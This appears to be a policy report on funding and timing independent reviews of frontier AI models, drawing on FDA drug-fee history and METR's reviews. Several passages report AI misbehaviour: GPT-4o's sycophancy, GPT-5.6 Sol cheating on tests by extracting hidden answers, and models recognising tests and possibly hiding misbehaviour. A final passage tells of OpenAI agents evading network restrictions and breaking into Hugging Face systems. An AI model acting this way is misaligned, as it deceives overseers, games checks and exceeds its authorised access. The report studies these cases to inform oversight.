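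The FDA aimed to collect $1.56 billion in drug fees in fiscal 2026. It had spent $1.77 billion on drug review in fiscal 2024, and that cost had been rising by about 9 per cent a year. The fees would cover 88 per cent of the 2024 cost, or about 73 per cent of the 2026 cost if it had kept rising at that rate, so the share for 2026 is probably between the two. Fees supply about half of the whole agency's budget, according to RAPS's *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees*.

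Congress has to keep paying too. The FDA can collect drug fees only if Congress gives the agency at least as much for salaries and expenses as it did in fiscal 1997, adjusted for inflation. The FDA must also spend a minimum amount of tax money on drug review. These rules stop Congress from using the fees to replace its own funding, but they don't require it to pay more as the work grows. Fees also didn't protect the FDA during the 2025 government shutdown, when it had no authority to accept them for the new fiscal year.

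The FDA's authority to collect drug fees next expires in September 2027, and the agency will need a new law to keep charging them, according to its page *PDUFA VIII*. The agency expected to end fiscal 2025 with only about ten weeks of fee money in reserve.

### How review speed becomes part of a bargain

Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates with the industry over what companies will pay and what the agency will promise in return. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes the performance goals as a way to make sure the FDA uses the money to reduce review times. Congress has the final say, but it votes after the two sides have settled the terms.

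The latest drug talks opened in July 2025, when Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, suggested lowering the fees. In February 2026 the FDA and industry discussed an industry counterproposal on fee incentives, according to minutes from the FDA (2026). The industry's side included staff from Vertex, Amgen, Pfizer and Eli Lilly. The talks covered general terms, not individual applications, but the FDA reviewed a Vertex kidney drug that year. In another meeting, industry representatives asked for more detail on the FDA's payroll and spending.

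Consumer groups were not parties to the agreement and met the FDA separately. At their sixth consultation, on 20 April 2026, they heard an overview of the proposed agreement and raised concerns about public health outcomes, transparency and independent researchers' access to data, according to FDA minutes. The technical negotiations ended on 15 May, according to the FDA, and the agency published the proposed letter for public comment three months later.

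The draft commitment letter would add a one-time discretionary extension of the goal date, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). So the companies paying for reviews helped decide when a decision made after the original goal date would still count as on time.

The device talks followed a similar course. Under the current agreement, manufacturers pay more so that the FDA's device centre can hire over 500 people, MedTech Dive reports. The draft for 2028 to 2032 includes the stricter De Novo goal and the elapsed-time targets described earlier, and would charge overseas firms more. MedTech Dive also reports that industry leaders broadly supported the draft at a public meeting, while patient groups wanted more emphasis on safety after approval.

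### Do fees make the reviewer dependent?

The best argument for fees is that they pay for staff. The FDA's drug review payroll in fiscal 2024 would cover about 5,900 full-time staff at the agency's average pay cost of $192,601 a year. Besides deciding on new drugs, these staff spend time advising companies. That year the FDA received 127 original applications and handled about 4,950 requests from companies for meetings or written advice. Congress could have funded this work from taxes before 1992, but it did not provide enough staff to keep reviews short.

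Fees also make the agency's income more predictable. Each year the FDA forecasts its workload and can raise the fees if it needs more reviewers, which a fixed grant from Congress would not allow. Philipson and Berndt estimate that the faster reviews saved patients many years of life.

Critics worry about regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. Even if companies can't buy an approval, an agency that needs its payers' support every five years has a reason to care about what they measure. The review goals measure whether the agency acted on time, regardless of whether its decision was right.

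The evidence that charging applicants for reviews has made the FDA's decisions worse is thin. The process plainly gives companies more influence over the goals than patients have, but it is much harder to show that this influence affects individual decisions. The studies of approvals near deadlines test the effect of the deadline, which the FDA would still face if taxpayers funded the whole review. Comparing drugs from before and after 1992 doesn't isolate the effect of fees either, because fees, deadlines and extra staff were introduced together. The FDA also still rejects applications from companies that pay it.

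The benefit of fees is easy to see, and the objections to them are mostly about the incentives they create. That is a good reason to keep a fee system that already works and change how the agency and the industry negotiate it. If a new system were set up in an industry with far fewer companies, it is unclear whether the same incentives would do more damage.

### What AI evaluators have to spend

Taxpayers currently fund the main public bodies that test frontier models. The US body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the government recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. If CAISI's staff cost as much per person as the FDA's, and it spent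 the same share of its budget on pay, $10 million would support about 33 people. The real number could easily be lower, because AI specialists can earn far more in industry. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that this made them hard to recruit.

The administration asked Congress to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, according to budget slides from its parent body, NIST (2026). A House bill would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million.

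The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has £66 million a year in funding, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for it, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The new money equals nearly two years' funding at the current rate.

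The EU's AI Office is part of a European Commission department, so its size is clearest from its staff numbers. It has more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members...*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit have 71 people between them, and that the Commission expects to add about 40 posts across the two in 2027. The organisation Pour Demain has called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

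### What a fee for reviewing AI might be

Suppose six developers each submit four models a year, for a total of 24 reviews. UK AISI, which opened in late 2023, had tested more than 30 models by mid-2026, according to the British science ministry, DSIT (2026). That is roughly a dozen a year, about half the pace assumed here. The table shows how much four possible budgets would provide per review and per developer if divided equally.

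| Annual budget | Cost per review | Cost per developer |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million (CAISI, fiscal 2026) | $0.4 million | $1.7 million |
| $28 million (requested for CAISI) | $1.2 million | $4.7 million |
| £66 million (UK AISI) | £2.8 million | £11 million |
| $100 million (Obernolte's estimate) | $4.2 million | $16.7 million |

These figures overstate the cost of testing alone, because the evaluators also do research and advise governments. Even so, Obernolte's estimate implies a fee close to the one for a new drug, which companies that spend billions of dollars a year on AI could afford. At the FDA's full cost of about $300,000 per staff year, the current American budget would pay for less than a year and a half of one person's time per review.

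If fees per review covered the whole cost, developers would have a reason to submit fewer models, particularly if testing is voluntary. The FDA's split, which raises 20% of the money from review fees and 80% from annual fees, would weaken that incentive. With a $100 million budget, each developer would pay $13.3 million a year whether or not it released anything, plus about $830,000 per review. Skipping a review would save a fifth of what it would if all the money came from review fees. Small developers would need a lower annual fee, or it could keep them out of the market.

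### Why a handful of payers is worse than thousands of products

In fiscal 2026 one drug application fee made up about 0.3 per cent of the FDA's target revenue, while about 2,800 programme fees supplied most of the rest. Large companies each pay many of these fees, so there are far fewer independent payers than products. But in the AI example each developer would supply a sixth of the evaluator's income. If one moved abroad, merged with a rival or refused to pay, the evaluator would have to cut its budget by a sixth or raise each remaining developer's bill from $16.7 million to $20 million.

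Six frontier developers could also agree on a bargaining position more easily than the whole drug industry. Drug makers differ in size, products and interests, and their trade groups have to reconcile those differences. The developers compete fiercely, but they would all benefit from quicker reviews and lower fees.

An evaluator can depend on developers for access and staff as well as money. The FDA can refuse to let a company sell an untested drug, while UK AISI relies on developers' cooperation for much of its early access to models. It also recruits from them. Its chief technology officer once led OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have worked at leading laboratories. Such people know how the companies work, but they may also hope to return to them. An evaluator that angered one developer could therefore lose income and access, and its staff could lose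 a possible future employer.

Outsiders would also struggle to detect any favouritism. Researchers have argued for years over data on more than 300 drugs without settling whether deadlines made approvals less safe. At 24 reviews a year, it would take more than a decade to gather that many cases, and the first and last models reviewed would have little in common.

Some developers already support work by public bodies. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to UK AISI's Alignment Project, a research programme, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI and Anthropic have also offered a separate British biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The government is giving the laboratory £100 million. Officials who rely on such gifts may hesitate to offend the donors, even though neither arrangement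 pays for a review of a model and credits cost a developer less than their face value.

### A levy, taxes, or fees without speed goals

General taxation avoids dependence on developers but leaves the evaluator dependent on politicians. CAISI's director lost the job in April 2026, within days of being hired, and the successor resigned a few months later, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Two former officials said the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It has also stopped publishing its research. In June Senator Ted Budd wrote to two senior White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). Critics quoted in the AP report fear that officials could soften the centre's findings to please the technology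 industry, so tax funding may not keep the industry's influence out. Others think closer ties to the president could bring more money.

Britain's larger budget shows that taxpayers can fund a serious evaluator, but a later government could cut that budget. The FDA's experience before 1992 suggests that legislators tend to underfund reviewers when few voters notice the resulting delays.

A levy that developers pay whatever the outcome of a review would provide steadier funding. Congress could charge each frontier developer a yearly sum based on its revenue or the computing power it uses for training, even if it submitted no models. A permanent law would remove the need to win companies' support for renewal every five years. The evaluator would still depend on a few companies, which could lobby to lower the rate, and a fixed formula could fall behind the workload. An automatic adjustment like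 the FDA's, along with a reserve that lasts a year or more instead of ten weeks, would reduce both problems.

Fees that are not tied to speed would more directly address the bargain behind PDUFA, in which drug companies accepted fees in 1992 in return for quicker reviews. Legislators would still set a deadline, but companies would comment on it like anyone else, and the evaluator's income would not depend on their agreement. The evaluator would also report on the quality of its work. For example, a second team could repeat a sample of reviews without seeing the first team's conclusions, and the evaluator could publish how often the two teams disagreed. Developers might well oppose such a law because their fees would not buy quicker reviews. Without pressure from the companies paying them, reviewers might also take longer than they need.

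A levy fixed by law, with review goals that developers do not negotiate, would keep most of the benefits of the FDA's fees while removing the most obvious source of influence. Congress should still provide some tax funding, as it must for drug review, so that the evaluator can keep testing a developer's models if the developer stops paying.

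## How often do frontier models change?

The fee example in the previous section assumed that each developer submits four models a year, or one every 91 days. The largest developers release models more often than that, and they also change models that people are already using.

### Named releases

METR, an American nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, keeps a dated log of the models it has tested. The table uses that log, from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, to compare three developers. Each date is when METR first added the model to the log, which can be weeks or months after its release.

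| Developer | Models and the dates METR added them | Days between dates | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini (16 April 2025), GPT-5 (6 August), GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (19 November), GPT-5.2 (4 February 2026), GPT-5.3-Codex (20 February), GPT-5.4 (10 April) | 112, 105, 77, 16, 49 | 77 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (4 April 2025), Opus 4.1 (6 August), Sonnet 4.5 (30 September), Opus 4.5 (19 December), Opus 4.6 (20 February 2026), Mythos Preview (8 May) | 124, 55, 80, 63, 77 | 77 |
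| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro (3 February 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro (15 April) | 71 | One gap only |

METR does not test every model, so the real gaps are probably shorter than these. For example, it had published no measurement for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. Google's single gap is weak evidence of its usual pace.

Release dates suggest a similar rhythm. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The next table covers some of the main releases from April to November 2026. The dates for GPT-6 and its successors come from *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work* (Riley, 2026), and the date for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026).

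| Model | Release in 2026 | Time since an earlier release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early April, to a few organisations | |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | About two months after Mythos Preview |
| GPT-5.6 | July | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | One to two months after GPT-5.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | 26 days after GPT-6 Astra |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 153 days after Fable 5 |
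| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November | 49 days after GPT-6.1 Sol |

Anthropic released Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 an average of 77 days apart. It at first considered Mythos too dangerous for general use, but took less than three months to release a public version with safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The American government helped delay GPT-5.6.

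OpenAI sells Astra for the hardest work and Sol as a cheaper everyday model. The two Astra releases were 75 days apart. If cheaper models such as GPT-6.1 Terra also count, OpenAI released new models on four dates in those 75 days, an average of 25 days apart. OpenAI had also planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but cancelled it because the model did not keep well enough to its assigned tasks and permissions in internal tests.

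A fair estimate of the time between releases is therefore 75 days for a developer's leading models and 25 days for all of OpenAI's models in a busy period.

### Changes between named releases

A developer can also change a model without renaming it. The most fundamental change is to the weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it responds. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch in May 2024, about one every ten weeks, and ChatGPT users saw the same name throughout.

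Other changes don't alter the weights. Developers can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions they place before each conversation, without any training. They can also change the safety filters that check what users ask and what the model replies. These filters can matter as much as the weights, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, according to *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*.

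Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic withdrew access to the model, restored it, and adjusted its biology filter to block fewer harmless questions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* also reports that most Claude applications send questions flagged by the cybersecurity filter to an older model, Opus 4.8, and those flagged by the biology filter to Opus 5. A small adjustment to a filter can therefore change which model answers.

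The developer can also give a model new tools, such as web search, or a longer context (the amount of text it can take into account at once). When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it changed its coding agent, Codex, so the model could keep notes after its context filled up. OpenAI says the older method of repeatedly summarising the work could lose details, such as why an earlier fix had failed. Another setting is reasoning effort, the amount of computation a model spends on a problem before answering. Anthropic reports some of Fable 5.2's test scores at one effort level and others at another.

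The software around a model can greatly affect its test results. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with software OpenAI had built for it, but only 62.7 per cent with the benchmark's standard software, according to the programmer Simon Willison. OpenAI's software preserved the model's reasoning from one step to the next and cost less to run, at $19,000 instead of $26,000. A reviewer who used only the standard software would have underestimated the model.

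A reviewer therefore needs to know what a model's name refers to. Developers often offer a pinned version, which always refers to the same weights, to customers who need stable behaviour. Approval of a pinned version lasts as long as the version does. But some names change what they refer to, as "GPT-4o in ChatGPT" did when it meant whichever version OpenAI was running at the time, and approval of such a name may soon apply to a model nobody has reviewed.

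Even with pinned weights, a model can behave differently in two products. For example, business customers who connect to Fable 5.2 directly have to set up the redirection of flagged questions themselves. A reviewer would therefore need a record of the whole configuration, including the system prompt, filters, tools, context length, effort setting and surrounding software.

A model can even change while outsiders are testing it. Early testers of GPT-6.2 complained that it got stuck in unproductive loops and stopped before finishing tasks. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that OpenAI believed some of them had missed last-minute improvements. If so, those testers' findings were partly out of date on launch day.

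### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented silent update is a change to GPT-4o in late April 2025 that made the model sycophantic and that OpenAI had to reverse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses "sycophantic" for a model that single-mindedly pursues human approval, for instance by flattering people instead of giving better answers. The updated GPT-4o also endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

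OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. After initial training, a model learns from examples of good answers. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which the developer scores its responses and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. The scores combine several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users.

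The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In some cases the model's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse.

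The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI's safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, and none of the tests required before launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and launched the update.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI did not actively announce the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. Its staff watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version was in use for about five days.

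OpenAI first explained GPT-4o's sycophancy on 29 April, saying it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces this explanation. OpenAI published a fuller account three days later. It promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the measurements looked good, to add tests for sycophancy, and to announce even subtle updates.

The reversal was much faster than a drug recall, but it depended on OpenAI running the model on its own computers and keeping the old version ready. The fault was also one that ordinary users could notice within days. A new weakness that only a skilled attacker would look for might have gone unnoticed for much longer. An outside reviewer might not have stopped the update either. A reviewer using OpenAI's tests would have seen the same good results, and the most useful warning came from testers who had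 no measurements to support it.

### How soon a finding ages

Review findings can go out of date even if the model they describe doesn't change, because newer models can do more. METR tracks this growth in capability with the time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Task length means how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model runs.

To get this figure, METR pays specialists to attempt over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the task's length. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

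*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. In January, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of about 131 days for models since 2023 and 197 days for its full series, so progress seems to have sped up. At the November rate, the horizon is multiplied by 2^(*t*/3.6) over *t* months, so it grows by about 60 per cent in the 75 days between leading models.

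Suppose a safety case argues that no current model could carry out a particular cyber-attack, because it would take an expert 80 hours and the longest time horizon of any model is 20 hours. Two doublings, which would take just over seven months, would close that gap. Some attempts would probably succeed sooner, because models can sometimes complete tasks longer than their time horizon, which marks a 50 per cent chance of success.

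A narrower finding that one pinned version failed a particular test with particular software stays true, but it becomes less useful to a regulator as people move to newer models. Evidence about safeguards can also become outdated, because attackers can use a newer model to look for ways around an older one's filters.

Forecasts also become outdated. On 14 January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would rise from about five hours, for Opus 4.5, to about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 per cent range from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

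The rate of growth is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

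Whether the trend applies to everyday work is more disputed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use models. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than the trend between June and October.

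METR itself found a similar weakness in work that requires judgement. When it asked models to design new AI tests, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Still, in a year the best models had improved at this task from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

Findings about different abilities probably go out of date at different rates. An attacker can usually tell at once whether an attempt to break into a computer has worked, which makes hacking similar to the tasks on which METR finds rapid progress. A reviewer should therefore assume that reassuring results on hacking will go out of date quickly. Evidence that a model cannot manage a long, loosely defined research project may last longer.

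### The cadence ratio

The cadence ratio compares the length of a review with the pace of releases:

cadence ratio = review time ÷ release gap

If the ratio is above one, the developer has a model's successor ready before the model's review ends. When a developer submits every model as soon as it is ready, the ratio is also the average number of its models under review at once.

The table gives the ratio for four review times, using the 75-day gap between leading models and the 25-day gap between all of OpenAI's releases in autumn 2026. The last column shows how much time horizons would grow during the review if they doubled every 3.6 months.

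| Review time | Ratio, leading models (75 days) | Ratio, all releases (25 days) | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 days | 4.0 | 12.0 | 6.7 times |
| 90 days | 1.2 | 3.6 | 1.8 times |
| 30 days | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 times |
| 14 days | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.1 times |

The FDA's timeline for reviewing a standard new drug is ten months, or about 300 days. If developers had to wait that long for permission to release a model and kept building at the same pace, the public would be using models four generations behind the newest ones in the laboratory. A 90-day review of a leading model, matching the FDA's goal for most medical devices, would end about two weeks after the model's successor was ready. The 30-day window in the June executive order would fit between releases of leading models, but not if every cheaper model also needed its own review.

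The review time in this formula should be elapsed time. A European drug review of 210 active days would have a ratio of 2.8 if only those days counted, but the clock-stops in the earlier example would extend it to 420 days, for a ratio of 5.6.

Silent updates further shorten the gap between changes. If a developer released a leading model every 75 days and updated its existing model as often as OpenAI updated GPT-4o, it would release or update a model about every five weeks. If every change were reviewed, the ratio of review length to this gap would rise to about 2.5 for a 90-day review and 0.8 for a 30-day one.

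The ratio counts a minor update the same as a new flagship model, and a low ratio does not mean that reviewers have enough time for a proper review. Some problems also develop faster than any of these reviews. A 14-day review of the April 2025 version of GPT-4o that started on release day would have ended more than a week after OpenAI withdrew that version.

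## How long does it take to check a frontier model?

The two longest review times in the cadence table came from drug and device regulators. Evaluators of frontier models have published some review times too, ranging from about four weeks to three months. The longest of these reviews each covered only one kind of risk.

### Testing a model before release

METR got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 four weeks before its release in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*. METR examined whether the model could automate AI research, survive outside its developer's control or sabotage important work. It did not assess alignment, which is whether a model pursues the aims its developer intended. Four weeks was generous at the time. A few months earlier, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI had cut testers' time from months to days.

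Evaluators can work faster on a model that differs little from one they already know. METR built on its GPT-5 evaluation when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR found no risky changes to the model's architecture, training incentives or means of acting, and measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend. But any mistake in the first evaluation carries over to the second.

In June 2026, METR (2026) had access to the final GPT-5.6 Sol model, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw reasoning. METR still could not measure the time horizon reliably, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

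The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. It relied partly on OpenAI's other test scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

METR does not say how many days it spent on GPT-5.6 Sol. The announcements of CAISI's testing agreements are no more specific. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* promised access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's major models before and after release, but set no minimum period. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* also gives no test length for the 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

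### Reviewing the developer's argument

Testers produce new evidence about a model, while reviewers of a safety case or risk report decide whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusion. Reviewing requires less computing power than testing, but more documents and more answers from the developer. The table compares the time METR spent on each of four such projects in 2026 with the 75 days between a developer's leading models.

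| Subject | Dates | Days | Ratio to 75 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 February (version reviewed) to 12 March (publication) | 29 | 0.4 |
| AI agents used inside four companies | 16 February to 16 March (assessment window only) | 28 | 0.4 |
| Automated research, in Anthropic's February risk report | 6 March to 8 May (publication) | 63 | 0.8 |
| AI-driven acceleration of research at Anthropic | 12 August to 5 November (publication) | 85 | 1.1 |

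The dates in the first two rows come from METR (2026) and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The third row has the most detailed timeline. It covers METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which assessed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. According to the review, METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on day 19, a draft on day 39 and its final versions on day 52. Anthropic then checked them for sensitive information, and METR (2026) published them on day 63.

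Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. It asked how likely the model was to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the lowest answer they could give was "<50%", which could mean 1 per cent or 49 per cent. Five people at first gave less reassuring answers, and Anthropic followed up with them. Its report said that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, but METR learned through correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

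METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It relied on its own tests and on the absence of credible reports of such automation during the model's months in public use. METR wrote that without outside evidence, it would probably have asked for much more information. Reviewers working before a release have no record of public use, so they might need longer than 63 days to reach the same confidence.

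The model was also no longer Anthropic's most capable by the time the review appeared. Claude Mythos Preview had come out before METR finished its draft, and the review did not cover it.

### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August. It ran to 186 pages and covered February to July, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR reviewed two sections at very different depths. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". The review appeared 67 days after the report.

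METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the section on automated research from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that they studied internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not have unrestricted access. They did not ask to use the unreleased models themselves.

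METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public report had said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version put the figure just under two and called a higher one plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators, which someone reading only the public report could not have done.

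The finding came 113 days after the date it concerned and four days before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. It is also hard for anyone else to check because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

METR's team spent about 27 person-weeks, and the part-time reviewers of DeepMind's safety case spent roughly 16. Anthropic's August report covers four kinds of risk. If each took 27 person-weeks to review, the total would exceed two person-years. CAISI's present budget could not pay for 24 reviews of that size a year. Ten people might still finish in the same 11 weeks by dividing the risks among them.

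### Which parts of a review can go faster?

Extra staff shorten a review only if they can work at the same time as everyone else. The table divides a review into seven tasks and gives an illustrative length for each.

| Task | Days | Can it run alongside other tasks? | Would more staff or AI help shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree the scope and get access | 5 | No, it comes first | A little |
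| Run automated tests | 10 | Yes | A lot |
| Get the best performance out of the model | 20 | Yes | Partly |
| Run a trial with human participants | 30 | Yes | Hardly, once it starts |
| Question the developer | 15 | Yes | A little, since the developer must answer |
| Weigh the evidence and write the report | 10 | No | Partly |
| Let the developer check for secrets | 5 | No, it comes last | A little |

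These tasks would take 95 days if done one after another. If the four middle tasks run in parallel, the review takes 50 days, because the other three finish while the human trial is still going. Doubling the speed of the automated tests and the search for the model's best performance would save no time, since the trial would still take 30 days. Without the trial, the review would take 40 days, or 35 with the faster testing. Even 35 days is longer than the 30-day window in the June executive order, so reviewers would have to start some of the work earlier or drop it.

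Getting the best performance out of a model is called elicitation. Testers try different instructions, tools and software. Changing the software can greatly change a score, as it did for GPT-6 Astra. In one automated test in the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks, experimental software more than doubled the standard score. Testers learn from each attempt what to try next, so ten teams working for two days may find less than one team working for 20 days. Testers also have to decide when to stop without being sure they have found the model's best performance.

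Human trials measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. In a biology trial, Anthropic found that experts using Opus 4.6 still made errors that would have ruined their protocols. Organisers have to recruit suitable participants and give them enough time to attempt the task, and more computing power doesn't make the participants work faster.

Questioning the developer can also take several rounds. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) drew on answers to more than two dozen questions. Some answers settled METR's objections, but others raised new doubts. For example, Anthropic disclosed that one set of experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 had probably done worse in them than reported. A developer may have little reason to reply quickly if it can release the model anyway.

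Reviewers can save time by starting before the model is finished. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 4.6, versions saved at different points in training, and found that each was stronger in different areas. To be cautious, it took into account the scores achieved by any snapshot in its final assessment. Outside reviewers could prepare on early snapshots, then repeat the most important tests on the final version. But much of the early work might no longer apply if the developer changed the model substantially at the last minute.

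AI can speed up the rest, but it adds risks. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it and to analyse the results. Anthropic judged the danger small for this model, but warned that a misaligned model could influence its own tests and that hurried staff might accept code they did not fully understand. A reviewer could use another developer's model instead, though people would still have to check its work.

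### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, so a good result does not prove that the model is safe. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could not get meaningful results from Opus 4.6 because the model recognised the tests too often.

Evaluators then have to investigate the tests as well as the model. They can make scenarios more realistic, read the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, and compare its behaviour with and without those signs. Anthropic also tried suppressing the patterns inside Opus 4.6 that represent awareness of being tested. METR still thought the evidence was weaker without a deeper analysis of this awareness, and expected models to recognise that Anthropic's scenarios were artificial. Every new scenario takes time to write and check, and a later model may recognise it as a test.

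More time with a model may not be enough to check it. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's visible misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to hide its misbehaviour. Telling whether it had done so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which METR says traditional testing before release cannot provide. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun to receive employee-like access, which could help with this and save time at the start of each review.

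Evaluators with better access would still need a method, and *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that nobody has settled how to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control.

### Publishing build time beside check time

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) proposed that developers publish two numbers for each new generation of model. Build time runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. Check time is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose contents the team set out in advance.

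They are concerned about review debt, which grows when a developer trains or releases a new model before anyone has properly assessed important problems with the last one. They do not claim that checking must be faster than building. Each developer would therefore announce in advance which checks it must complete before taking the next major step. An independent supervisor would time both the building and the checking, since developers could otherwise adjust the figures.

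The main example is an incident at OpenAI. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in its internal training and tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's own engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July, about two months later.

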